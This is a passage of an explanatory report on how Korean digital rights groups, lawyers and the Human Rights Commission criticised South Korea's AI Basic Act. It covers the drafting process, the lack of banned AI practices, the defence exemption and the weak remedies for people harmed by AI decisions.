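# Civil society criticism of South Korea's AI Basic Act

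## What is the AI Basic Act, who criticised it, and how was it passed?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full title presents it as a framework law for developing AI and making it trustworthy, and some English sources call it the AI Framework Act. The country's parliament, the National Assembly, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act combines state support for the AI industry with duties for "AI business operators", which are companies and public bodies that develop AI or provide products and services using it. Korean digital rights groups, human rights lawyers and the National Human Rights Commission have objected since the early drafts that the law promotes the industry and does little for the people AI systems affect.

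### What the Act contains

The Ministry of Science and ICT shaped the bill, writes the detailed rules and enforces them. On the day of the vote, the ministry (2024) summarised the law under three headings: national bodies for AI policy, support for the industry (research, training data, data centres), and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI.

The Act devotes more articles to supporting the industry than to anything else. The chapter on developing the technology and fostering the industry has 17 articles, while the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten, only six of which deal with what operators themselves must do (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Counting articles is a crude measure, since a single article can impose a heavy duty. Still, lawmakers have continued to expand the industry chapter, adding three of its 17 articles by amendment, including one on helping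 to pay for the use of AI products. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim on changes to the rules under the Act, dates one amendment to 30 December 2025, three weeks before the Act came into force.

The duties depend on the kind of AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum outlines them in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. "High-impact AI" is AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in an area listed in the Act, such as energy, healthcare, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis, public decision-making or education. An operator must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the operator needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records of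 all this. It must also "endeavour" to assess the system's impact on basic rights. Public agencies are to favour products with such an assessment when they buy, which gives operators an incentive to carry one out.

Operators of generative AI must tell users beforehand that a product runs on AI, label its output as AI-generated, and clearly disclose when sound, images or video that could pass for real are synthetic. A separate article covers very large models, those trained with more computation than a threshold set in the enforcement decree (the presidential decree that fills in details the Act leaves open). Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea.

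The ministry can investigate and issue corrective orders, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright, and it does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. Most of its protections apply to the "user", meaning whoever receives the AI product or service. A patient or job applicant whom the system assesses is not necessarily the user.

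### The critics

Four organisations have led the criticism, usually in joint statements. Minbyun, or Lawyers for a Democratic Society, takes part through its Digital Information Committee. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy is a civic watchdog with interests well beyond technology. The Institute for Digital Rights does research, policy work and public education. The Digital Justice Network provides web hosting, e-mail and mailing lists to unions and civic groups, and campaigns on privacy, free speech and surveillance.

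The Digital Justice Network was formerly called the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which it belongs. The old name appears in most of the documents from the years before the Act passed. The organisation still signed as Jinbonet in October 2024 but was using its new name by December 2025.

These bodies are closely tied. Activists founded Jinbonet in 1998, and the Institute for Digital Rights followed in 2015 with Jinbonet's support, according to the institute's director, Yeo-kyung Chang, in a June 2026 interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*. Chang and Jinbonet's head, Byoung-il Oh, also worked with a teachers' union officer and others to write much of *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues,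 2025), the fullest account of the Act from the critics' side. The two digital rights organisations therefore take nearly the same position on AI law.

The National Human Rights Commission is a state body, but its recommendations bind neither the ministry nor the Assembly. Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that in 2020 the commission asked for safeguards in an earlier bill to promote the AI industry. In May 2022 it issued human rights guidelines on AI. Oh wrote in an early 2024 article for APC that Jinbonet activists helped with the research for those guidelines and for the commission's tool for assessing AI's impact on human rights. The commission mostly agrees with the groups, and its agreement carries official standing, but because of this shared work its view is not entirely independent of theirs.

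### "Permit first, regulate later"

The early dispute was over the principle of "permit first, regulate later", which the government adopted in its national AI strategy in December 2019. Under this principle, companies may bring a new AI technology to market, and the state writes restrictions afterwards if they prove necessary. Civil society responded in May 2021 with a declaration, signed by 120 organisations, that called for an AI law with a national supervision system, transparency and public participation, risk assessment, and redress for people harmed.

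The ministry was by then preparing its own law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by Sangchul Park (2026), a legal scholar at Seoul National University, gives the fullest account of the process. The ministry gave the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency, and set up four successive task forces between 2020 and 2023, made up mainly of law firm practitioners, scholars and other experts. Lawmakers then proposed eleven bills. Park explains that Korean ministries often have members of the Assembly propose their legislation because members' bills are exempt from the public notice and regulatory impact assessment required for government bills.

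On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee approved a merged bill that contained the principle. Chang and colleagues, citing the minutes, say that the members hardly debated the main issues. The software industry already knew about the bill. The day before, its lobby group BSA (2023) had written to both the committee and the ministry, naming the member's bill that it understood to be the basis of the merged text. BSA thanked them for the chance to comment, though this may have been only a courtesy. It also described the merged bill as under final review by both the committee and the ministry, which supports the critics' complaint that the ministry was in effect running the process.

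The groups objected to more than the slogan. In his article for APC, Oh wrote that the bill neither required providers to control the risks of AI nor penalised them for failing to do so, and that it offered no remedy to anyone harmed by AI. The groups sent the full committee an opinion paper and demanded that it stop the bill. The ministry replied on 26 April 2023, and the groups responded with a written rebuttal. On 21 August the Human Rights Commission sided with the groups, recommending to the Speaker that the Assembly delete "permit first, regulate later" and add provisions against rights violations and discrimination, including human rights impact assessments.

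The ministry dropped the principle but made few other concessions. According to Chang and colleagues, it removed the clause without adding to operators' responsibilities, and told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". It then pressed for a vote around the AI summit that Seoul hosted in May 2024. The bill lapsed without a vote when the Assembly's term ended that month.

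Park attributes the delay to objections from the activists and the commission. Those objections probably did slow the bill, but the Future of Privacy Forum points to another hurdle, the political uncertainty around the April 2024 general election.

### From nineteen bills to one Act

The new Assembly started again, and the committee eventually merged 19 drafts (the Future of Privacy Forum counts 20). According to Shin & Kim's note on the Act's passage, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the then ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together. Every member of the ruling party signed Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which the critics treated as the government's own. It left out "permit first, regulate later" but otherwise resembled the bill that had just lapsed. Because AI affects so many fields, the groups asked for a special committee that would involve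 the Assembly's other standing committees, but they did not get one.

The science committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024. On 31 October the four groups published *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a civil society opinion paper that reviews eleven of the pending bills clause by clause. It is the best record of what they wanted shortly before the committee settled the text. They found that two of the bills, one from each side of the Assembly, still contained the principle of "permit first, regulate later". Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill had an article on prohibited AI, and it left the list of prohibitions to a decree. Only Hwang Hee's bill gave people a right to demand an explanation or to object, and it gave that right to "users". All the bills put the ministry in charge, but the groups wanted an independent authority because they thought the ministry leaned towards promoting the industry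 and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The ministry held that Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum. The groups replied in the opinion paper that the harm had already begun. They cited a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers after it brought in an AI service, and an industrial robot that mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death. These cases show that AI was already harming people, but they are weaker as arguments for the particular duties the groups proposed, since a duty to explain an AI system's decisions would not have kept the call-centre staff in their jobs. The paper's other argument was harder for the ministry to answer. An existing informatisation law already allowed the state to support new technology, and the ministry had budgeted about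 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025, so promoting AI hardly needed a new law, let alone a rushed one.

The committee rushed anyway, merging the bills on 26 November 2024 after two subcommittee meetings. In the process, "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI". Park shares few of the groups' aims but is just as critical of the quality of the work. He writes that fights over public broadcasting dominate the committee. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology, and he blames their uneven expertise for flaws such as overlapping rules on synthetic content.

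The groups had written their own draft law. They worked on it through 2023 and opened it to more activists and experts at a forum that November. The draft aimed to prevent risks from AI and create procedures for redress, but it never reached the Assembly as a bill. Instead, the groups filed it as a legislative petition on 3 December 2024, through Kim Nam-geun of the opposition Democratic Party. By then the committee had finished merging the bills. Chang and colleagues describe the petition as a stepping stone for later amendments.

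On that same 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He soon withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The AI bill continued through the crisis almost undisturbed. It reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, where the chairman argued for passing it straight away. According to the minutes that Park quotes, he said that if parts turned out to be unfinished, "it would be proper to resolve them by an amendment". The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December. In a second article for APC, Oh recalled that there was no partisan disagreement and that only civil society organisations were critical.

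### What the critics won, and how much they mattered

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the final text was better than the ruling party's bill. It dropped the principle of "permit first, regulate later". It defined "affected persons" as people whose life, safety or rights an AI system affects, and let them file reports and complaints. Its list of high-impact uses included the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school. Its basic principles included a right for affected persons to a meaningful explanation, where technically and reasonably possible. The ministry gained the power to investigate violations and order corrections, and the labelling rules for generative AI became stricter.

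Several of these changes match requests in the October opinion paper, generally in a weaker form. The groups asked for a definition of AI compatible with the OECD's, and the Act's definition of an "AI system" follows it. They wanted the high-risk list to cover AI in education and vocational training, including systems that allocate places or watch for cheating, but in this area the Act lists only pupil assessment. They also asked for compulsory impact assessments, but the Act requires only an effort to carry them out. These similarities do not prove that the groups caused the changes, since the effort-only assessment, for example, was already in a bill by the opposition member Lee Hun-ki.

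The groups rate their own influence as low. Chang and colleagues write that the Act "largely excluded key regulations that civil society has been demanding", such as prohibitions, direct penalties and remedies. A year later more than a dozen organisations, including all four groups, repeated the complaint in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* (2025), saying that very few of the opinions they had submitted throughout the process were adopted in the law. Chang put it more strongly in the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview, saying that the ministry-led process had excluded civil society altogether. Oh went too far in writing for APC that no lawmaker had fought to protect citizens from the risks of AI, since the groups' own opinion paper welcomes parts of the bills by Hwang Hee, Kwon Chil-seung and Lee Hun-ki, even if nobody got the stronger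 parts through committee.

Park gives the groups a far larger role. He writes that they had "significant influence" and helped push Korea towards a law on the European model, with one set of rules for AI across all sectors, when most leading AI countries were regulating sector by sector. According to Park, the ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry, and its officials have "informally implied" that it accepted regulatory provisions because it could not otherwise win over the activist groups and the progressive lawmakers.

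Park has a stake in the debate. He discloses that ministry grants funded his article, and says he remains free to criticise the ministry. He also has a role in the Global Cooperation Division of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which sets national AI policy and has asked for the Act to be amended. A draft from a subcommittee he chaired served as the prototype for that request. As early as 2021, he advised the ministry against copying the EU. His account that activists and an ambitious ministry steered the country off course supports the change in policy he wants. The groups also have a stake, since their account of being excluded supports their demand to reopen the law.

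The two accounts can both be right, because Park's evidence concerns why the Act has a regulatory part at all, while the groups' evidence concerns how weak that part is. A ministry that needed the critics' acquiescence had reason to include duties but little reason to make them strict. Park's claim about the European model is harder to establish. It relies on informal remarks by officials, and he himself says the ministry had another motive for a law covering every sector, because it wanted authority over a new field that other agencies were competing for.

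Accounts differ on when the groups won their one clear victory, the removal of the "permit first, regulate later" clause. Park dates it to the Assembly that passed the Act, while the groups say their objections had already led to its removal in the previous Assembly. The opinion paper suggests how the two accounts arose. The clause was removed from the merged bill before that bill lapsed, and two lawmakers then put it back into their own bills.

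## Why does the Act ban no AI practices and exempt defence and national security?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and companies that violate a ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Korean Act has no such article, and the four groups object both to this omission and to the Act's exemption for defence and national security.

### What the groups wanted to ban

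In their October 2024 opinion paper, the groups used the EU's list as their model and highlighted four examples: social credit scoring as practised in parts of China, the face database that the American company Clearview AI built from internet photographs, real-time remote biometric identification, and predictive policing. They asked whether Korea meant to allow such systems by not banning them. The table compares their position with the eight bans in Article 5 as the EU adopted it in 2024.

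| Practice banned by Article 5 | The groups' position in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation through subliminal or deceptive techniques | No mention |
| Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty | No mention |
| Social scoring | Ban |
| Predicting that a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality traits | Ban on "predictive policing", without the EU's qualification |
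| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | High-risk duties for all emotion recognition |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | High-risk duties for remote biometric classification |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public by law enforcement | Ban |

On emotion recognition, the groups asked for less than EU law, which forbids most uses by employers and schools under Article 5. The paper only gives examples, so the groups may still oppose manipulation even though it isn't mentioned. In a report on the draft decree carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Byoung-il Oh of the Digital Justice Network later listed the exploitation of human vulnerabilities among the EU bans that Korea lacked.

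The groups also objected to how Kwon Chil-seung's bill was written, because it left the prohibitions to a decree but put broad exceptions in the law itself. They wanted the law to spell out the prohibitions and each exception to be no broader than necessary. Because the bill also punished violations, they thought people should be able to read in the law what it forbade.

### The immigration project

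From April 2019 to October 2021, the Ministry of Justice let private companies train facial recognition software on about 170 million immigration records. Chang and colleagues report that the records covered Koreans and foreigners, and combined face images with passport numbers, nationality, year of birth and gender. Twelve companies used the records in a government laboratory without clear service contracts, because the government intended to select the best performers later. Nobody told the travellers or asked for their consent.

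The Ministry of Science and ICT jointly ran the project, which aimed in part to help the domestic AI industry. An agency under the ministry valued the face data at 500 billion to 1 trillion won, noting that companies would otherwise have to get each person's consent and pay them 20,000 to 100,000 won to collect such data.

Korean law already covered this use of data, but it gave the travellers little help. The Ministry of Justice relied on the Immigration Act, which lets officials use biometric data for entry and departure inspections. Chang and colleagues argue that this permits only a one-to-one check of a traveller's identity, whereas the project aimed to pick out and follow individuals among many people. But the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority, accepted the ministry's legal basis. It fined the ministry 1 million won, but only for giving late notice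 that it had outsourced the processing. About 20 people asked whether the companies had used their data. The ministry refused to answer, saying it could not identify anyone from a face image alone, and later destroyed the training data. A constitutional complaint that civil society groups filed in July 2022 was still pending in December 2024.

The EU ban on real-time identification, which Chang and colleagues cite against the project, would probably not have stopped it. The ban covers the use of such systems by law enforcement, and these companies were still developing theirs. The preamble to the EU Act also excludes border control from what counts as a publicly accessible space. The ban on scraped face databases does not fit either, because the images came from the government's own files. Hundreds of airport cameras also filmed passengers, but this was to train a detector of "abnormal behaviour",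 not to build a database of faces. The case is therefore better evidence for stricter data protection than for a list of banned practices.

### The police cameras

The police project comes much closer to what the EU forbids. The National Police Agency, the science ministry and the industry ministry developed cameras that recognise faces and behaviour to identify and track people in public places in real time. The budget was 32.5 billion won. The police finished testing the system in November 2023 at a control centre in Anyang, a city near Seoul, then set aside another 750 million won to improve it and extend it nationwide.

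Article 5 would forbid police to use such a system for general street surveillance, but its exceptions go beyond the victim searches and counter-terrorism that Chang and colleagues mention. Police in the EU may also use live identification to find missing people or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. The Korean project began as a way to find missing children and suspects, so EU rules might allow some of its original purposes.

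The EU ban on crime prediction would cover less of the Korean plans. In their programme for 2024 to 2028, the police intend to forecast crime patterns from past data and to assess the "individual risk levels" of stalkers and sex offenders. The ban applies to predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur, and it probably does not cover risk scores that start from a person's proven offences.

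The AI Basic Act does not ban the cameras, so their legality depends on ordinary police and privacy law. The police cite a provision on research and development, but Chang and colleagues doubt that it authorises using the finished technology on the public. The Personal Information Protection Act also requires a legal basis for processing personal data. The AI Basic Act adds only its duties for high-impact AI, a category that includes biometric analysis for criminal investigation and arrest.

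Courts can set limits too. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse stored personal data automatically with almost no restriction. But a constitutional case takes years, and someone has to bring it. If the Act had included a ban, South Korean police would have known the limit before they spent money on such systems.

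### "Only the European Union has bans"

According to Chang and colleagues, the government opposed a list of prohibited practices because no country outside the EU had one and because bans could hold back the industry.

The first reason was already too broad in 2024. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, noted in its work on AI "red lines" that local and regional laws had banned some technologies. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices. Since January 2024, Korea's own election law has prohibited realistic deepfake videos in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The government's claim was more defensible if it meant that no other country had a general AI law with a list of bans like Article 5.

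Even that narrower claim is now out of date. Park lists several places where general AI laws or regulations have since taken effect. Peru's regulation took effect on the same day as the Korean Act and prohibits, among other things, mass surveillance without a legal basis. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and forbids AI that exploits the weaknesses of vulnerable groups. In the United States, a Texas law in force since January 2026 bars public bodies from social scoring. Bills in Brazil and Chile, which had each passed one chamber when Park wrote, also list forbidden uses.

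The government could still answer that these are not the countries Korea competes with. Park points out that the United States at federal level, Britain, Japan, India, Israel and Singapore have avoided a single AI law for every sector, and that the trend since 2025 has been towards lighter regulation. Even the EU proposed in November 2025 to delay its rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, but that proposal did not suspend its bans, which have applied since February 2025.

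How much a ban would cost the industry depends on the practice. Korea has no evident social scoring industry to protect, but the state has spent heavily on live facial recognition and hopes to sell the results. Yet the revenue the police report is modest. Their first five-year technology plan brought in 428.5 million won from technology transfers, and exhibitions in 2023 led to export contracts worth 3.98 million dollars. These figures cover police technology in general, so a ban on one kind of system would put only part of this revenue at risk.

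The groups also used the industrial argument in favour of bans. In the opinion paper, they wrote that companies would resist a ban once they had built a product, and that letting them develop something the state might later forbid was bad for industry. This is persuasive where a later ban is likely. The police cameras also show how quickly a government can acquire an interest in a technology. The science ministry helped to build them while shaping the bill that could have restricted them. It was therefore hardly a neutral judge of what to prohibit, though that does not prove its objections wrong.

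### The exemption for defence and national security

Article 4 excludes an AI system from the Act if it was developed and deployed "exclusively for national defense or security purposes" (the Future of Privacy Forum's English wording) and is designated by presidential decree. Its operator is exempt from all the Act's duties, including human oversight and risk management.

Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for defence or national security, a camera network that the police used against ordinary crime should stay under the Act even if an intelligence agency used it too. The second condition, which requires a presidential decree, lets the government control which of the remaining systems are exempt. Article 4 does not itself name the body that decides which systems qualify, and the government can issue or change a decree without a vote in the Assembly.

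Article 2 of the EU AI Act similarly excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body does so. An excluded system therefore becomes subject to the EU Act once someone uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. The EU exclusion requires no designation, whereas the Korean Act still covers a purely military system that the decree leaves out. On paper, this makes the Korean exemption narrower.

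Critics can answer the comparison with the EU by pointing out that its treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited the EU's power to regulate it. Korea's National Assembly doesn't face that limit. ARTICLE 19, European Digital Rights, Access Now and other organisations also backed proposals to narrow the European exclusion, arguing that the EU Act's minimum safeguards should cover national security.

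The Korean exemption appeared late. When the groups reviewed eleven bills in October 2024, they did not mention such an exemption. They asked for the law to list AI used by the military or intelligence agencies for espionage, counter-intelligence and weapons as high-risk. A month later, the committee's merged bill contained the exemption, which Oh, writing for APC, called a "toxic clause". Chang and colleagues state that the National Intelligence Service, the country's main spy agency, had asked for it. They cite no document, but a late request would explain why the exemption appeared only in the merged bill.

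The groups distrust the agency because of what they call its long history of human rights violations and political interference. In the best-known recent example, its officers posted comments online to influence voters in the 2012 presidential election. The courts later sent its former director, Won Sei-hoon, to prison. The groups distrust the armed forces because soldiers had entered the National Assembly to enforce President Yoon's martial law. The Assembly still passed the exemption about three weeks later.

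The groups accept that these systems may need special rules. Chang and colleagues propose that the Act cover them by default, with special laws departing from it where necessary. The government and the Assembly replied that separate legislation should govern the field. On 17 December 2024, members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee disagreed about the scope of the bill. The ministry answered similarly that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

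Both sides allow for special laws but differ over what should apply until those laws exist. The groups want the Act's ordinary duties to apply, whereas under Article 4 none of the Act does. A practical argument for the exemption is that the Act lets science ministry officials inspect an operator's premises and records, which would be awkward in an intelligence agency. That is a reason to change who does the inspecting, not to exempt weapons systems from the duty of human oversight.

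### The plan for a separate law

The promised legislation has been slow to come. On 6 November 2026 the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy adopted a framework for all future AI legislation, as Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). In about 29 months, members of the Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI, and the council wants ministries to amend existing laws before they write new ones. It makes an exception for defence and national security, where it sees a gap in the law and intends to pursue a separate act.

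The same framework offers little to those who want bans. For companies, the council prefers clarifying existing rules to adding new duties. It promises fast legislation if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. That could lead to a ban, but only after the danger had appeared, and the groups argued for acting earlier.

The defence law is still only a plan. Kim says the next step is to give priority to examining a separate law, but mentions no bill, deadline or ministry in charge of drafting. Meanwhile, the national AI action plan of February 2026 makes AI-based defence one of its twelve strategic areas. According to a draft amendment to the defence procurement decree, the defence ministry has also created an assistant minister's post to support the development and use of military AI. A law written in that setting could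 mainly promote AI, as the groups say the Act itself does. The council has not said whether the new law would provide for human oversight or outside inspection, or prohibit any uses.

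## What can a person do if an AI decision harms them?

The AI Basic Act offers little to people harmed by AI decisions. It defines "affected persons" and states that they should receive an explanation, but operators owe their enforceable duties mainly to "users". Under the ministry's interpretation, the user is often the organisation that made the decision.

### Explanation, notice and complaints

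Article 3 provides for an explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, but only as a basic principle. It doesn't specify who must give the explanation, and it sets no procedure or deadline. Yeo-kyung Chang of the Institute for Digital Rights criticizes the law in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* for leaving unclear how people can obtain explanations or challenge decisions.

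Affected persons can also complain to the ministry, although it is holding off on most investigations during a grace period. A complaint can lead to action only if an operator has broken one of its duties, and the Act provides no compensation for the person who complained.

Article 31 of the Act requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. Park notes that the enforcement decree lets them do this in a contract, a manual or a notice on the packaging, none of which a patient or job applicant is likely to see. Yang Seung-yeop (2025) of the Korea Labor Institute notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, that even users who receive the notice can only go without the product if they object.

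Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to have a plan for protecting users and a plan for explaining results. It does not specify who should receive the explanations, so the ministry could have read it together with Article 3 and interpreted it in favour of affected persons. According to Park, the ministry's guideline instead focuses both plans on the user.

### The rejected applicant

Park uses a hiring example to show the effect. Company A develops hiring software, B resells it, and C uses it to choose staff and rejects D, an applicant. The Act lists hiring as high-impact, but the ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring, so this report assumes the software makes the decision alone.

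| | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Provider: manages risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible | Operator: carries the high-impact duties and must protect C |
| B, the reseller | Distributor: lighter duties, such as checking for the mark that shows a product meets EU rules | Operator: carries most of the same duties as A and must protect C |
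| C, the employer | Deployer: oversees the system, tells D about it and explains its role in the decision | User: owes D nothing under the Act and receives protection |
| D, the applicant | Affected person: can ask C for an explanation and complain to a regulator | Affected person: A and B should consider D's interests, but only as a recommendation |

The right to an explanation in the EU column comes from Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of a high-risk system. This right may not help European applicants much yet, because the European Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The EU Act does not award D compensation either, but it does let D ask for an explanation from the organisation D dealt with.

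The developer of an AI system must prepare the grounds for its results, and the company providing the service must carry out the explanation plan, but both duties are owed to the user, such as an employer. The person affected by the decision, such as a job applicant, has no contract with either company and may not know that they exist. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview on the rights of affected persons, Chang describes what happens when someone asks a public institution why its hiring software rejected a candidate. The institution replies that it bought the software from another company and that the software gave the candidate a B grade. The law gives employers little reason to find out what is behind such ratings, and Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that they often cannot explain them.

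According to Park, the ministry's guideline sets an expectation that operators will try to compensate users such as C after an incident. Park considers this excessive because C can already claim its losses under its contract. There is no equivalent expectation for the applicant, who has no contract to rely on.

The four groups made this their central complaint in a joint statement on 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect. They objected that the law protects "users", meaning the hospitals, financial companies and public institutions that use AI systems, but leaves out the people on whom these bodies use AI. Industry lawyers describe the law in much the same way on this point. *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026) quotes Junho Lee, a partner at the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, who says that the question of which organisations the Act covers causes the most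 confusion.

### Why the ministry treats the employer as a user

The ministry exempted C, though the Act did not require it to. The Act divides operators into those that develop and provide AI and those that provide products or services using AI developed by others. Many readers took the second group to include companies like C. Park explains that the ministry worried about burdening every industry that uses AI, so it stressed the word "provide". The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI excludes companies that use AI internally for their own business and those that only pass on AI results as part of a product or service.

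Park suspects that the ministry was also acting out of habit. It regulates telecommunications, where the law protects business customers because network operators have power over them. A software developer rarely has that kind of power over a hospital or a large employer. This is conjecture, but it would explain why officials found it natural to protect a company from its supplier.

The ministry's reading is easier to defend for the employer than for the hospital, because an employer that screens applicants isn't obviously providing them with a service. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose a patient plainly is, and only the guidelines' second exclusion excludes it from the Act. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a patient could still argue that the hospital is an operator.

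That argument might still not help the job applicant. Even if a court held that C was an operator, Articles 31 and 34 would oblige C to inform and protect its users, and D may not be one, because applying for a job does not clearly count as "receiving" an AI product or service. To protect D, the Assembly would have to change both who carries the duties and who benefits from them.

The ministry seems to have seen the gap, because its guidelines recommend protections for affected persons. The guideline on operators' duties distinguishes users whom the AI directly affects from users whom it doesn't. A person who uses a health app is in the first group, and C is in the second. For the second group, the guideline recommends that operators design their protection plans with affected persons in mind. It also asks them to try to assess how well the system protects these people's rights, and to gather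 their opinions every three or six months.

Park objects that this has no basis in the Act, which refers only to users, and that it leaves companies unsure whether to follow the Act's wording or its purpose. There is also a practical problem, because A and B are supposed to collect the opinions of applicants they never meet, while C, which has all the applicants' addresses, is not required to do anything.

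### The impact assessment

The impact assessment in Article 35 is the only duty for high-impact AI that clearly concerns affected persons, but operators need only "endeavor" to carry it out. Any assessment must consider groups who are especially vulnerable to AI. Park points out that an operator that skips the assessment faces no corrective order or fine. It loses only the preference that public agencies give to assessed products.

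The ministry also makes the company that provides the product responsible for the assessment, which in the hiring example would usually mean A or B. Neither knows who will apply to C or how much C's managers will rely on the score. The EU Act makes the organisation using the system responsible for its assessment, but requires one mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers. An ordinary private employer would be exempt there too, so the comparison with the EU is weaker here than for the right to an explanation.

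The Human Rights Commission had already prepared a more demanding tool for assessing AI's effect on human rights. The 2024 tool has 72 questions in four stages, from planning through analysis to remedy and publication. The commission wanted the ministry to distribute it to public agencies and companies for voluntary use until a law required assessments.

The ministry had its own agency write a guideline instead, and plans to adjust it once the EU publishes a template. In the January interview, Chang complains that the ministry keeps the budget and staff for impact assessments to itself and shuts out the commission. She adds that the draft rules covered privacy, discrimination and similar rights but neglected labour and health rights, which fall under other ministries. Chang says an assessment works only if affected people can take part and the operator has to respond to what they say. Article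 35 gives affected people no right to take part or to see the result.

### What other laws offer

Chang is right that the AI Basic Act lets C off, but D has some rights under data protection law. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, applies to organisations that make fully automated decisions using personal data, so it covers C whatever C's status under the AI Basic Act. D can ask C to explain the decision and to have a person review it. If the decision significantly affects D's rights or duties, D may also refuse it. Organisations must publish the criteria and procedures they use for such decisions.

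These rights have large gaps. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision is based on the person's consent, a contract or a specific legal provision, and employers routinely ask applicants for consent. C can also reject a request if it has a justified reason. Most importantly, the article does not apply if a person at C genuinely makes the final decision, even if that person relies heavily on the software's score. The ministry's guideline on high-impact hiring has a similar limit, so an employer that adds a human decision-maker may not be covered by either law.

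European law has had the same problem. In the interview, Chang says that drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court over how algorithms scored them and assigned them work. The strongest protection in the EU's data protection regulation applied only to fully automated decisions. The EU later adopted a directive on platform work that, in Chang's account, drops the word "fully" and lets unions and other worker representatives obtain information and intervene. Chang considers it a model for Korea.

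People can also sue for compensation, but this is slow. In December 2020, a company launched Iruda, a chatbot it had trained on private messages without proper permission. The data protection authority penalised the company in April 2021, but victims did not win damages in court until August 2025, in what the interview's notes call the first such ruling. The Human Rights Commission had rejected a complaint about Iruda from Chang's institute because the chatbot was not a human being.

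The people in the Iruda case could at least show that the company had used their data, but the travellers whose immigration records the Ministry of Justice gave to AI companies could not, because the state refused to confirm whose records it had used. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the Constitutional Court dismissed the travellers' complaint in 2026, on the ground that the project had ended and no violation was continuing. D would face a similar problem of proof in an ordinary lawsuit, because D would need information that A and C hold to prove that the software discriminated.

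### Welfare decisions

Losing a welfare benefit can do more harm than being turned down for a job, and Yang argues that the Act neglects welfare. The state already combines data on people's property, work and unpaid phone bills to find those who may need help. Yang warns that using AI to choose recipients from such data could put much of a person's daily life under surveillance. A biased AI system for detecting benefit fraud could also take away money that people need to live on.

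Yang is right that the Act's wording contains nothing specific on social security, but the high-impact list does include decisions by public bodies on who is eligible for public services, which should cover many benefits. Yang's criticism of the duties is stronger. The Act lists areas where AI may be dangerous but does little to explain what an agency must do there, or what a claimant can demand. A welfare office that buys a fraud-detection system for its own use looks much like C in the hiring example, so under the ministry's reading it would be a user.

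Article 37-2 excludes automated administrative decisions that another law permits. Claimants can still appeal against these decisions through the ordinary administrative procedures, but those do not guarantee an explanation of how the software works.

Yang proposes naming social security in the decree, writing guidelines with the welfare ministry, and requiring checks for bias before and after an agency uses a system. None of these changes would need a new law. Yang also thinks the national AI committee should consist of people who shape social policy and represent different groups in society. Technical experts would explain AI to the members instead of serving on the committee.

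### More rights or narrower duties

Chang would go further than changing who counts as a user. In the January interview, she proposes rights at three levels and explains them partly with the example of call centres.

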